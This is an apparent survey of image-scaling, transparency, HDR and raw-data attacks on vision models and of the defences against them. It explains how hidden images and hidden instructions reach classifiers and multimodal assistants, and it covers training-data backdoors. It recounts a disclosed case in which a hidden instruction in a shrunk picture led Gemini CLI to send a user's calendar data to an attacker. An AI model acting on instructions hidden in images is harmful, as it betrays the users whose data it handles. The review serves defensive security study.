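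The trick can also hide poisoned training data. In *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, Quiring and Rieck (2020) planted a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. They added a small black square to some training pictures and gave those pictures a label of the attacker's choice. With 5 per cent of the pictures changed, the trained model gave that label to almost any picture with the square. Hiding the square so that it appeared only after resizing did not lower the success rate, and a person checking the training pictures would have had trouble finding it. The conditions favoured the attack because TensorFlow shrank the pictures by a factor of exactly 8 and so read only 1 pixel in 64. More recent attacks hide written instructions for multimodal assistants that become readable only after the picture is shrunk (*Chameleon*, 2025; Zhao,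 Ji and colleagues, *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, 2026).

### Repairing the pixels that matter

A company may not want to change its resizer, because the model was trained with it. Quiring and colleagues proposed repairing the photograph before resizing it instead. The defender knows exactly which pixels the resizer will read, so their filter replaces each one with the median of the surrounding pixels that the resizer doesn't read. In the row of sky, the neighbours of the darkened pixels have a value of 200, so the filter restores the darkened pixels to 200.

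In tests, the filter stopped every ordinary attack and restored the photograph's original prediction in at least 99.6 per cent of cases. On clean photographs it left at least 98.9 per cent of predictions unchanged. A faster version, which copies a random neighbour instead of computing the median, is noisier and kept between 89 and 98 per cent of predictions on clean photographs, depending on the resizer.

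To get past the median filter, an attacker has to change the neighbouring pixels too. The team found that the attack began to work only when it could alter about 40 per cent of the pixels in each window, but altering even 20 per cent left clear traces.

### Detecting the attack

Repair and robust resizing stop an attack without revealing that anyone tried it. Someone who downloads training pictures may want to know whether any were altered for an attack. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) compares two families of detectors.

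One family of detectors looks for the regular grid of changed pixels. A Fourier transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of waves, turns such a grid into bright spikes. For a model with a 224 × 224 input, the spikes lie at multiples of 224 from the centre, so the detector can check those positions. The earlier detector in *Decamouflage* (2020) counted spikes anywhere, and in the 2023 tests it did no better than guessing, because ordinary photographs also have spikes, such as those produced by a car's radiator grille.

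Detectors in the other family work on the pixels. They can shrink the picture, enlarge it again and compare the result with the original, or they can apply the median filter and measure how much the picture changed. The table gives the accuracy of five detectors, averaged over several resizers; guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Detector | Whole picture hidden (%) | Small trigger hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|
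| Position of the spikes | 100.0 | 81.0 |
| Strength of the spikes | 99.9 | 89.8 |
| Median filter, whole picture compared | 99.8 | 50.2 |
| Median filter, compared patch by patch | 96.5 | 76.4 |
| Shrink, enlarge and compare | 98.5 | 49.7 |

The best detector raised no false alarms, but each test used only about 290 clean photographs, so the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 1 per cent. For a service that receives a million pictures a day, that could mean thousands of false alarms daily.

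An attacker who knows about the spikes can suppress them. When the team weakened the spikes to a fifth of their strength, the strength detector's accuracy on small triggers fell from 87 to 48.5 per cent, and the triggers worked as well as before. With whole hidden pictures, the detector's accuracy fell from 99.9 to 63 per cent, but the attack's success rate also dropped to 84 per cent and the pictures lost contrast. The team expects the pixel-based detectors to be harder to evade, because enlarging a picture uses every pixel and cannot hide what the shrinking revealed. They did not test this, and they concede that an attacker might get past the patch-by-patch detector by spreading a trigger over several patches.

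### Attacking the resizer and the classifier together

All these defences assume that the attacker wants to hide a complete picture. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021) asked what happens if the attacker hides only an adversarial example, which differs slightly from the properly resized photograph. A median filter that can stop an attacker from replacing a sky with a sheep may not stop one who changes pixel values by two levels.

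Suppose the nine neighbours of a pixel have the levels 196, 197 and so on up to 204, so that the median is 200. To lower the median to 50, an attacker must lower five of the nine by about 150 levels each. But to raise it to 202, the attacker only needs to raise the 200 by two levels and the 201 by one, a total of three levels. Raising the average by two levels would take a total of 18. For small changes, the median is therefore easier to move than the average.

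Gao and colleagues built this into HopSkipJump, a decision-based attack that adds random noise to a picture and uses the resulting label changes to estimate the direction in which to alter it. If the noise covers the whole photograph, most of it lands on pixels that the resizer ignores. Gao and colleagues instead generated the noise for the small picture and mapped it back to the pixels that the resizer uses. For the median filter, they also replaced the median with a weighted average when estimating the direction, because the median often stays the same when a single pixel changes.

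The table gives their results for a ResNet-50 after 20,000 queries per picture. The photographs were 672 × 672 pixels, and OpenCV's bilinear resizer shrank them to 224 × 224. The size of the change is its ℓ2 norm divided by the scaling ratio, so that changes to pictures of different sizes can be compared. An attack counts as successful if this size is at most 1.

| Attack | Median size of change | Success rate (%) |
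|---|---|---|
| On the classifier alone | 0.94 | 53 |
| On the pipeline, ordinary noise | 0.82 | 60 |
| On the pipeline, noise aimed at the resizer | 0.28 | 90 |
| On the pipeline with median filter, filter ignored | 2.31 | 34 |
| On the pipeline with median filter, filter taken into account | 0.68 | 67 |

When the attacker took the median filter into account, the system was easier to attack than the bare classifier. A tester who ignored the filter would conclude the opposite. The filter still cut the attack's success rate from 90 per cent with no defence to 67 per cent. When Gao and colleagues call it ineffective, they mean that it leaves the attacker some benefit from the resizer.

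The resizer's arithmetic determines how large that benefit can be. The ratio of 672 to 224 is 3, an odd whole number, so OpenCV read only 1 pixel in 9. An attacker can put the change for the small picture into those pixels, and dividing its norm by 3 makes it count as a third of the size. In a second experiment, on photographs of faces, the median change after 20,000 queries was 3.58 for the classifier alone, 1.17 at a ratio of 3 and 0.70 at a ratio of 5. The reductions, by factors of 3.1 and 5.1, are close to the ratios themselves. An attacker gains nothing this way if the resizer uses area averaging. The smallest change that moves the average of a block of nine pixels by one level is to move all nine by one level. This has three times the norm of a one-level change to the single pixel in the small picture, so dividing by 3 gives back the original size.

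Combining the two attacks works better than running them one after the other. Gao and colleagues also tried computing an adversarial example for the small picture first and then hiding it in the photograph. This did worse with 20,000 queries than the joint attack did with 5,000, because the example only just fooled the model and small errors in hiding it were enough to undo it. Rounding errors can have the same effect.

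The joint attack also worked on Tencent's commercial image service. The test used 100 photographs, with 3,000 queries for each at a cost of $1.18. The joint attack succeeded on 51.7 per cent of the photographs within a budget of 2, compared with 21.8 per cent for the ordinary attack. Tencent had told Xiao and colleagues that a fix was under way, but this result suggests that its resizer still ignored pixels.

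Four of the five add-on defences that Gao and colleagues tested failed in this sense: the median filter and the three detectors from *Decamouflage*. The hidden changes were too small for the detectors to tell attacked photographs from clean ones. Quiring and colleagues left this attack out of their tests because it depends on the model, so it is unknown whether the more precise detectors of 2023 would do better.

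The random filter, which picks each replacement pixel by chance, survived. Over many runs it gives all the neighbours equal weight, as area averaging does. Area averaging and Pillow's bilinear resizing also survived, even against an attacker with full knowledge of the model. The random filter changes more of the answers on clean photographs, so the robust resizers are the better choice where a company can retrain its model or accept a small loss of accuracy. They remove only the advantage that resizing gave the attacker. Even with area averaging, the classifier itself can still be attacked, and HopSkipJump fooled it on 53 per cent of the photographs in the tests above.

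## Can transparency and camera processing create the same gap?

Some image formats let pixels be partly transparent, so what a person sees depends on the colour behind the picture. Many vision systems discard the transparency when they load the file. An attacker can use this difference to show people one picture and a model another, without resizing. Camera processing is a harder target, because an attacker must alter the sensor's data before the camera turns it into a picture.

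### How transparency works

A PNG file can store four numbers for each pixel: red, green, blue and alpha (α), which is the pixel's opacity. An α of 0 means fully transparent and an α of 1 fully opaque, with 256 levels in an ordinary file. To display the pixel, a program mixes its colour with whatever lies behind it, a step called alpha compositing:

displayed = α · colour + (1 − α) · background

Take a dark grey pixel with a level of 40 in each colour and an α of 65/255, or about 0.255. On a white web page it appears light grey:

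0.255 × 40 + 0.745 × 255 = 200

A loader that drops α passes 40 to the model. The table shows how the same pixel looks in other programs, using background colours that *AlphaDog* (Xia and Chen) and *Can You Trust What You See?* (Yi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) list for common software.

| Treatment of the pixel | Resulting level |
|---|---|
| Blended with white (web browsers) | 200 |
| Blended with mid-grey, level 150 (Preview on a Mac) | 122 |
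| Blended with dark grey, level 64 (Photos on Windows 10) | 58 |
| Blended with black (many video players) | 10 |
| α dropped | 40 |

### Two pictures in one PNG

To exploit this, an attacker stores the picture meant for the model in the colour channels and works out the α that makes people see the other one. On a white background:

α = (255 − visible) / (255 − hidden)

For a visible level of 200 and a hidden level of 40, this gives 55/215, the α of the example pixel. α can't exceed 1, so the visible picture must be at least as light as the hidden one at every pixel.

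McKee and Noever (2024), in *Transparency Attacks*, demonstrated the attack on GPT-4 Vision, the model that then handled images in ChatGPT. Where people saw an aeroplane at an airport gate, the model described a mushroom cloud. They also list sixteen systems that, given a file with a hidden picture of the Apollo 11 mission, recognised only that picture. A month later, Noever and McKee (2024), in *Exploiting Alpha Transparency in Language and Vision-Based AI Systems*, extended the attack to Google's Gemini. They also gave GPT-4 Vision a share-price chart that rose for human viewers and fell for the model. Another file showed people a portrait of Thomas Edison and hid an instruction to tell a joke about a Tesla car, which the model followed. These are individual examples, and the 2024 papers report that the method needed tuning by hand.

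Xia and Chen, who presented AlphaDog at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested the attack more widely, on 80 open-source models and 20 commercial services, and found that 98 of the 100 dropped α. The exceptions were Google's Cloud Vision and its chatbot Bard, which blended the picture with a solid background. This may be why Bard had resisted McKee and Noever's first attempts. The sample is less varied than it appears, since 19 of the systems are versions of one object detector, YOLOv3. Whether a system drops α depends on the code that loads the image. OpenCV's standard loading function returns only the three colours, while Pillow and TensorFlow can also return α, but the programmers had usually discarded it.

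Xia and Chen report that every attack image worked on all 98 systems that dropped α. In one street scene, people saw a speed limit of 20 and ChatGPT read 75. In a photograph where people saw Joe Biden, Amazon's Rekognition identified Barack Obama with 99.9 per cent confidence. The attacker doesn't need to query the model or know anything about it, and one file works on every system that drops α. As with image-scaling attacks, the model can classify the picture it receives correctly.

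### Colour, background and file format

The attack works only on greyscale pictures or on grey areas of colour pictures, such as the speed limit sign. Each pixel has a single α, which mixes all three colour channels with the background in the same proportion. Suppose the hidden pixel is grey at level 40 and the attacker wants people to see an orange-brown of red 200, green 120 and blue 80. On a white background, red needs an α of 0.26, green 0.63 and blue 0.81, so no single α can produce that colour.

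An image viewer with a different background can also reveal the hidden picture. Suppose two neighbouring pixels should both appear at level 200 on white, and their hidden levels are 0 and 200. On the dark grey background of Windows 10 Photos, they appear at 50 and 200, so the hidden picture is clearly visible. Xia and Chen therefore keep the hidden picture below a fifth of full brightness, or level 51. Hidden levels of 0 and 51 then appear at 50 and 61, a much fainter difference.

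All 20 people in their user study saw the intended picture and noticed nothing odd. Their evidence for grey backgrounds is weaker, because the mean squared error they report, below 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, still allows a typical difference of up to 72 levels out of 255.

PNG worked on every system, while support for TIFF, WebP, GIF and SVG varied. An ordinary JPEG has no alpha channel, so a website that converts uploads to JPEG closes the gap if it shows people the converted file. That file contains the visible picture if the converter blends α, or the hidden picture if it drops α.

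### Transparent video

Yi and colleagues applied the idea to video in an attack called α-Cloak. Many video players put a black background behind transparent video, which simplifies the formula to displayed = α · colour, so the visible video has to be darker than the hidden one. The team limits the visible video to 40 per cent of full brightness and keeps the hidden video above that level. People therefore see a dim picture, while the model receives a pale one. Formats such as WebM and Apple's ProRes 4444 can store α, but the common MP4 format can't.

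The team combined pairs of driving videos and ran five object detectors on the results. On average, the detectors' boxes overlapped with the labelled objects in the hidden video by 44 per cent and with those in the visible video by 8 per cent. Gemini 2.0 Flash described the hidden video in all three examples shown.

The abstract claims 100 per cent success in every scenario, but the results for Open-VCLIP, a video classification model, are lower. Across 6,660 combined videos, its top answer was the hidden video's class 71.56 per cent of the time and the visible video's class 0.06 per cent. The attack delivered the hidden video to the model, but the model did not always classify it correctly, perhaps because it was grey and had lost contrast.

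### Have services changed?

Castañeda (2024), writing for the University of Texas at San Antonio, reported that Xia and Chen were working with Google, Amazon and Microsoft on the problem. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested AlphaDog again in *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels*. They made 100 files that showed sexual content to people but harmless content to software that drops α.

Eight of nine multimodal models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, flagged all 100 files, while Grok 4.7 flagged none. The eight models therefore received the visible picture, most likely because the software that prepares their input now blends transparent images with a light background.

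Content moderation services did much worse. Tencent's service flagged every file, but the services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Alibaba flagged none. All six had flagged greyscale copies of the same pictures, so the loss of colour doesn't explain the failures. The five services that missed the files may still drop α, or they may blend with black, which would make an AlphaDog image almost entirely dark.

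### Blending before the model

A few lines of preprocessing code are enough to stop the basic attack, although Noever and McKee argued that fixing the problem would require retraining models and changing their architecture. The serving framework vLLM pastes the image onto a white background of the same size, using α as a mask, so the model receives what a person would see on a white page.

The code has to recognise every kind of transparency. A PNG without an alpha channel can still mark certain colours as transparent in a separate part of the file called tRNS. According to OSV, vLLM already blended images with an alpha channel correctly, but it converted tRNS images straight to RGB, which made invisible elements visible. The current code checks for both. vLLM also loaded only the first frame of an animated PNG or GIF, according to OSV, so a user could watch an animation while the model received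 a single frame.

Blending with a fixed colour closes the gap only if people see the image on the same colour. Suppose the system uses white and the user's app has a black background. A pixel with a level of 107 and an α of 95/255 appears at 40 on black and at 200 on white. More generally, the two results differ by

(1 − α) × (difference between the backgrounds)

An attacker can make an image with transparency differ by up to 255 levels between two backgrounds if one is black and the other white, by up to 191 if one is white and the other is the dark grey of Windows 10 Photos, and not at all if the backgrounds match. Noever and McKee had already made images for dark-themed apps, and Xia and Chen made separate images for systems that add a background.

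No single background colour suits every image. Yi and colleagues recommend black for video because many players use it, while vLLM uses white by default. githubusersel asked the OpenCLIP project, which develops an open-source image model, about this in *What is impact on the image embedding result when the alpha channel*. A reply said white is probably right more often than black, but that the correct colour depends on the image. A more reliable fix is to blend the image with a background once and give that copy to both the user and the model.

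Xia and Chen propose a detector instead. It blends the image with each of 256 greys and compares the distribution of brightness in each result with that of the raw colours. It reports an attack if the two overlap by less than 5 per cent. The detector classified 1,000 attack images and 1,000 ordinary PNGs correctly. But the overlap is always complete for a fully opaque image, so only ordinary images with transparency test whether the detector raises false alarms. It would wrongly flag a transparent picture with a black logo covering 4 per cent of it if the file also stores black in the transparent area.

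### Two pictures in one JPEG

Shen and colleagues found a way to create the gap without α. Many phones now save high dynamic range (HDR) photographs as a normal JPEG plus a gain map, which tells HDR software how much to brighten or darken each pixel. Older software ignores the map and reads only the normal picture. With brightness on a linear scale from 0 to 1, an HDR viewer at full strength calculates

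displayed = (base + 1/64) · 2^g − 1/64

where 1/64 is the offset that the attack sets and g is the value in the gain map. To turn a base of 0.8 into 0.1, the attacker sets g to −2.82. Each colour can have its own g, so the method works for full-colour pictures. Over 400 test images, the displayed picture differed from the intended one by an average of 1.27 levels.

All six moderation services and all nine multimodal models missed the sexual content in each of 100 such files. The attack works only in a viewer that supports HDR, and it fails if a website removes the gain map. Shen and colleagues also built a check that compares the two versions of the picture. It caught all 600 attacks in their main test and raised one false alarm on 134 ordinary phone photographs. Their attempts to get past it by changing individual characters of text succeeded in one of 100 cases.

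### Changing the sensor data

A camera's image signal processor turns raw sensor data into a picture. It corrects faulty sensor cells, adjusts brightness and white balance, and fills in missing colours. Most sensors have a red, green or blue filter over each cell, so each cell records only one colour. If a green cell lies between red cells with values of 190 and 210, simple processing averages them to give it a red value of 200. The processor then reduces noise, adjusts tones and sharpness, and usually compresses the result.

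Li and Chen (2022), in *Adversarial RAW*, altered raw data so that the finished photograph looks normal but becomes a different picture when software shrinks it. Changing one raw value can affect several finished pixels, so the attack has to take the whole process into account. It looks for raw data that minimises

change in the finished photograph + c · error in the shrunken picture

Both terms are mean squared differences. A larger c makes the hidden picture clearer but also makes the changes to the photograph easier to see. Li and Chen recommend c = 2.5.

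The researchers could compute gradients directly for two simple processors. OpenISP is more complex, so they trained a neural network to imitate its output on raw data and used the network's gradients instead. They made 100 altered raw files this way. After OpenISP had processed the files and OpenCV had shrunk the results, a classifier gave every picture the label of the one hidden in it.

It is less clear how well the changes escape notice. Li and Chen set a limit of 0.025 on their measure of the change to the raw data, and did not ask people to look at the photographs. With bicubic resizing, the change exceeded this limit for two of the five hidden pictures.

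In this attack, the camera processing only carries a pattern from the raw data into the photograph. The resizer creates the gap by skipping pixels, which reveals the hidden picture. A resizer that averages all the pixels should therefore weaken the attack. Li and Chen found that applying an average or median filter to the raw data reduced the attack's success rate to zero, but they had not designed the attack to withstand a filter.

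The attack requires much more access than AlphaDog, which needs only an uploaded file. The attacker has to edit the raw data before the processor receives it, and must know the resizing method and the model's input size. They also need either the processor's gradients or the ability to run enough raw data through it to train an imitation. Phones differ in how they process photographs, so a file made for one camera may fail on another. Anyone who can edit the finished photograph can use an ordinary image-scaling attack instead, so altering raw data is mainly useful against systems that accept raw files or whose sensor data an attacker can reach.

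## What has this meant for multimodal assistants?

If an attacker hides a sheep in a photograph, a classifier returns the wrong label. A multimodal assistant can also read text in pictures, and many assistants can send email, search a calendar or run commands. An attacker can therefore hide an instruction in a picture that the assistant may follow. Security researchers did this to several commercial products in 2025. In their most serious example, they stole calendar data through an assistant that could act without asking its user.

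### Why assistants shrink large pictures

Classifiers such as ResNet-50 need pictures of one fixed size. Assistants accept almost any size but still shrink large pictures, mainly to save time and money. An assistant's model cuts a picture into small squares and turns each one into a token, the unit it also uses for text, so a picture with more pixels takes more computation.

In Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide to sending pictures to Claude, each token covers 28 × 28 pixels and the largest permitted picture is 8000 × 8000 pixels. At full size, that picture would take 81,796 tokens, and a thousand of them would cost about $327 at Claude Opus 5.5's price of $4 per million tokens. Anthropic caps each picture at 4,784 tokens for Claude 4.7 and later models, which cuts that cost to about $19, and at 1,568 tokens for older models. Under the resizing rule in Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*,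 each side of the picture shrinks from 8000 pixels to 1932 for the newer models, a factor of 4.1, and to 1092 for the older ones, a factor of 7.3.

Other companies make similar trade-offs. Google's *Media resolution* lets developers choose between 280 and 2,240 tokens per picture for Gemini 3 and 4, with a default of 1,120. Cohere gives the example of a picture of 10,000 × 20,000 pixels that shrinks to 1024 × 2048, a factor of almost 10 on each side. In OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, a picture of 6000 × 6000 pixels is rejected as too large for GPT-5.6 at "original" detail but shrunk to fit at "high" detail.

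In a user study by Quiring and colleagues, participants missed most hidden pictures when the resizer skipped pixels and shrank each side by more than a factor of 5. Images sent to Claude's older models can shrink by more than that, while those sent to the newer models shrink by less, but the risk also depends on which resizer Anthropic uses.

### When text in a picture becomes an instruction

A language model receives the user's request and the material to work on as one sequence of tokens, and it cannot reliably tell instructions from data. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in the model's input so that the model follows it as an instruction. Google's security team, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), calls the attack indirect when the text arrives in outside material such as an email, a document or a calendar invitation. An image can also contain such text.

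*Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) tested this with pictures of a tiger, some containing text that told the model not to describe what it saw. All the models could read the text, but only the larger ones, including GPT-4o and the 72-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, followed it correctly. Better models may therefore be easier to attack in this way, unless their developers train them to ignore such text. The text in these pictures was visible to anyone who looked, but an attacker could hide it from the user by making it appear only when the image is shrunk.

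### The Trail of Bits disclosure

Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, from August 2025, describes pictures whose text becomes readable only after an AI product shrinks them. The security firm made the attack work on Gemini's website, API and command-line tool, Gemini CLI. It also worked on Vertex AI Studio, Google's site for developers, on Google Assistant on an Android phone, and on Genspark, an AI service from another company. Trail of Bits believes that many more products are vulnerable. Its post gives no success rates or picture sizes, so it shows that the attack is possible on these products but not how reliable it is.

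The firm also released Anamorpher, a tool that makes such pictures for nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizing. For bicubic resizing, it starts from a photograph with large dark areas. It brightens selected pixels so that, in the small copy, a dark area turns red around letters that stay black.

This works because the resizer gives some pixels much more weight than others. When OpenCV's bicubic method shrinks a picture by a factor of four, each new pixel depends on a 4 × 4 group of original pixels. The middle four have a weight of 0.35 each, and most of the others have slightly negative weights. Raising the red level of the middle four by 100 raises the new pixel's red level by 141. The group's average red level, which is roughly what the eye sees from a distance, rises by only 25.

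To find out which resizer each product used, Trail of Bits sent test patterns, including checkerboards, concentric circles, bands and slanted edges, and looked for the traces each resizer leaves. If a picture of alternating black and white columns, each one pixel wide, is shrunk by a factor of four, nearest-neighbour resizing turns it entirely black or entirely white, while plain bilinear resizing and area averaging both turn it grey. A single thin black line can then distinguish those two, because only bilinear resizing can lose it. Bicubic resizing leaves light and dark fringes beside sharp edges. An assistant can describe a test pattern in words, whereas Xiao and colleagues had to infer a service's resizer from labels such as "zebra".

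The calendar theft took place in Gemini CLI. Trail of Bits connected it to Zapier, a service that links apps such as calendars and email. The default configuration marked Zapier as trusted, so Gemini could use all its tools without asking. A user then gave the program a harmless-looking picture. The program showed no preview. Gemini read the hidden text in the small copy, and Zapier sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. If Gemini CLI had asked for approval, the user could have stopped the transfer, even without knowing about the hidden text.

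Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size upload, not the smaller copy passed to Gemini. This may be worse than showing no image, because it reassures users who check what the model received.

### How Google responded

Neither the Trail of Bits post nor SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* includes a response from Google or mentions a fix. The abstract of a follow-up talk at Black Hat Europe, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), doesn't mention a fix either. It names the same products and extends the idea to audio processing and to dithering, which imitates colours with patterns of dots.

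Google had described its general defences against prompt injection before the disclosure. They included training Gemini to ignore injected instructions and using separate models to detect them. Google (2025) said in June that it also notified users when it had blocked an attack. Google DeepMind (2025) had said in May that training a model to ignore injected instructions does not make it completely immune. The Trail of Bits demonstrations came later, so the defences evidently did not stop every attack.

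Google did fix a different flaw in Gemini CLI that summer. According to SC Media, the security firm Tracebit reported in June that the program could run data-leaking commands without displaying them, and Google released a fix on 25 July. Google said its security relied on sandboxing, which isolates the program from the rest of the computer, though Tracebit noted that the sandbox was off by default. A sandbox would probably not have prevented the calendar theft, because the data left through Zapier, which already had access to it.

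Google has since changed how Gemini handles large pictures, though not necessarily for security reasons. Gemini 2.0 cuts and scales them into tiles of 768 × 768 pixels, according to documentation quoted in a forum post, *Strange image token counting with gemini-2.0-flash*. The current documentation instead sets a token budget for each picture. An attacker would probably have to remake a picture designed for the old system, but the change doesn't rule out the attack.

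### Adapting the picture to the model's answers

*Chameleon*, from December 2025, describes an attack that repeatedly sends a picture to the model, scores the answer and adjusts the picture. The score rises with success and falls with visible changes and low confidence. According to the abstract, the attack succeeded 84.5 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 32.1 per cent for static attacks, which don't use the model's answers.

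These figures deserve little weight. The paper's results section gives different ones: 87 successes in 100 trials with a simple search, and 91 in 100 with a genetic algorithm, which combines and randomly alters several candidate pictures. It contains no results for static attacks. The query counts are also inconsistent. Successful attacks took 23 to 32 rounds on average, and every round needs an answer from the model, but the paper reports only 12 to 16 queries per trial. At the reported average of 26 seconds per query, even 12 queries would take more than five minutes, while the reported average time is two to three minutes.

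It is also unclear how the method produces a readable instruction. The published algorithm starts from random noise and has no step that writes text. It learns from a single score per query, which is very little information for arranging 57 million pixel values into words. The paper counts any unintended classification or response as a manipulated decision, and the rate of manipulated decisions is identical to the success rate. Some of the successes may therefore be cases where noise confused the model.

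The changes may have been visible. Their average size (root mean square) was 18 to 22 levels, more than twice the common limit of 8, and the researchers did not ask people whether they could see them. The researchers used only 20 pictures and one model.

### Text that appears at 64 pixels

Zhao and colleagues ran a more careful test in November 2026. They used an image generator to create scenes instead of altering photographs. The scenes are full of fine texture, such as woven fabric, dense leaves or striped shadows, and their areas of light and dark form letters. Shrinking the picture blurs the texture but leaves the letters.

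They generated 5,000 pictures and kept the 3,269 in which a model called Qwen2.5-VL could read the hidden text at 64 × 64 pixels but not at 512 × 512. They trained the generator on these, then made 300 test pictures from 30 hidden instructions and ten kinds of scene. They did not change the test pictures after seeing how the four target models responded.

Each target model received every picture at both sizes, with a request to describe it and report any text. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, which did not see the pictures, compared the replies with the hidden instruction. An attack succeeded if the target model reported the instruction from the small picture but not from the large one. The table gives the success rates.

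| Model | Shrunk to 64 × 64 (%) | Shrunk to 128 × 128 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 15.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.7 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 62.7 | 17.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.3 | 7.0 |

The average fell from 58.8 per cent at 64 pixels to 17.7 per cent at 128, 6.9 per cent at 224 and 5.6 per cent at 336. Much of the effect doesn't depend on the special training. QR-Monster, an existing generator that can embed text-like patterns in scenes, averaged 41.1 per cent at 64 pixels without it.

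Zhao and colleagues describe the reduction to 64 pixels as a stress test, not as a model of what real systems do. Claude, for example, doesn't shrink a 512 × 512 picture, so the attack would need other software to make a thumbnail first. Uploading a larger version of the same picture probably wouldn't help the attacker. If the attacker enlarged it to 8000 × 8000 and Claude shrank it to 1092 × 1092, the letters would be twice as large as in the 512-pixel version, where the models had failed to read them. An attacker could fit smaller letters into a larger picture, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

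The success criterion compares two replies from a model, which Zhao and colleagues say does not show that people can't see the text. A person might be able to read the letters at full size or notice them in a thumbnail.

They also tested whether the pictures could influence web agents, which are models that operate a browser. Each agent visited a page containing one of the pictures, ordinary controls and controls that belonged to the attacker. Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden instruction in 67.7 per cent of cases, up from 37.3 per cent in the baseline, and GPT-4o in 30.3 per cent, up from 12.7. But the agents rarely did what the attacker wanted. Gemini did so in 4 per cent of cases, compared with 2.3 per cent in the baseline, and GPT-4o in 3.7 per cent, compared with 1.7. With 300 pictures, these increases amount to five and six cases, which could be due to chance.

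### What each remedy removes

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads, because a system that never shrinks a picture can't reveal text by shrinking it. Anthropic now offers developers a setting that rejects oversized pictures instead of shrinking them. The company presents this as a way to keep pixel coordinates accurate, but it also prevents shrinking from revealing text. The setting is off by default and doesn't apply to PDF pages, which Anthropic converts to pictures at a size the developer can't control. Developers can also shrink pictures before sending them, but the same problem then occurs in their own app if users still see only the original.

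Choosing a better resizer is a partial alternative. Trail of Bits advises against relying on it, since an attacker may find a way to exploit any particular method. That advice seems too pessimistic for ordinary image-scaling attacks, because area averaging and Pillow's bilinear resizing withstood attempts by Quiring and colleagues to hide a whole picture. The advice is correct for the textured scenes, because their letters survive averaging. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, area averaging lowered the attack's success rate only from 68 to 67 per cent, and median filtering, blurring and JPEG compression did no better.

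Zhao and colleagues' own defence, ScaleGuard, compares the text a model reads in the 512-pixel picture with what it reads in nine smaller versions. It rejects the picture if text absent from the large version appears consistently in the small ones. This cut the attack's success rate from 61.4 to 24.3 per cent. After the attackers retrained their generator to evade it, ScaleGuard still cut the rate from 42.5 to 15 per cent. It raised no false alarms on 110 clean pictures, though with so few tests the true rate could be nearly 3 per cent. It also has to run a model ten times per picture, and they do not report how long this takes.

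A preview lets the user see the shrunken picture, though it doesn't prevent the shrinking. Trail of Bits recommends one for every product that transforms pictures, including command-line tools. The preview must show the exact copy that the model receives, which Vertex AI Studio's did not. Someone must also look at it, so it offers little protection when an agent opens pictures on web pages or in emails on its own.

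Asking the user to confirm sensitive actions works regardless of how the attacker hid the text, and would also protect against visible text and injections that involve no picture. For this reason, Trail of Bits considers general defences against prompt injection stronger than any measure against image scaling. In its Black Hat talk, it also recommends the action-selector pattern, in which the model can only choose from a fixed list of actions. But users may approve requests out of habit, and Trail of Bits notes that earlier attacks on coding agents got round the confirmation step by changing the program's settings. Confirmation also doesn't help if the hidden text only makes the assistant give a false answer, such as the wrong total for an invoice, because there is then no action to approve.

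## Can an attacker work around a pipeline it cannot see?

An attacker who doesn't know a service's preprocessing and sees only its output labels can still use standard attacks, but will waste much of the effort on changes that never reach the model. Sitawarin and colleagues measured this waste and found that an attacker can avoid most of it by first working out what the preprocessing does, which often takes fewer than a hundred queries.

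### How preprocessing wastes queries

*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) divides query-based black-box attacks into three repeated steps, and says that a successful attack usually takes hundreds to thousands of queries. HopSkipJump, a typical example, starts from an image the system already misclassifies and moves it towards the clean photograph until the label is about to flip back. It then tests many small random patterns and averages them to choose its next direction, counting those that restore the correct label as negative.

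If the system shrinks a 1024 × 1024 photograph to 224 × 224 by nearest-neighbour resizing, the label depends on only about a twenty-first of each pattern, but the attack attributes the label to the whole pattern. The unused part makes the final change larger without affecting the label. If a pattern is too small to survive rounding, the query is wasted, because the model receives the same array as before and returns a label the attacker already knew.

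Sitawarin and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 with 1,000 ImageNet images, allowing 5,000 queries for each. They measured the average ℓ2 norm of the change that fooled the system, on the 0-to-1 scale. With its default settings, HopSkipJump needed a change of 3.7 on the bare model and 28.5 when the resizer came first, which is the source of the paper's sevenfold figure. Part of that gap arises because the default settings suit a bare model. When the team tried several step sizes and kept the best, the changes needed were 3.6 and 16.5.

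The remaining factor of 4.6 is almost exactly the ratio of 1024 to 224. In both cases the change has a root mean square size of about 2.4 levels per value, but the unaware attack changes the whole photograph, even though the resizer ignores 20 of every 21 pixels.

### Attacking the small picture

An attacker who knows that the system shrinks everything to 224 × 224 can send pictures that already have this size. The resizer leaves them unchanged, so every query tests the model directly. The same trick works for cropping. At the end, the attacker has a small picture y that fools the model and needs the photograph closest to the original, x, that shrinks to y. If M is the matrix of resizing weights, the answer is

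x + M⁺(y − Mx)

The bracketed term is the difference between the picture the attacker wants and the one the photograph currently produces. M⁺, the pseudo-inverse of M, converts this difference into the smallest change to the photograph, as measured by the ℓ2 norm.

Take a new pixel made from three quarters of an old pixel at level 200 and one quarter of another at 180. Its level is 195, and the attacker wants 200, which is 5 more. For a single new pixel, M⁺ is the list of weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here that sum is 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 0.625, so M⁺ is (1.2, 0.4). Multiplying by 5 gives changes of 6 and 2, and the old pixels become 206 and 182:

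0.75 × 206 + 0.25 × 182 = 200

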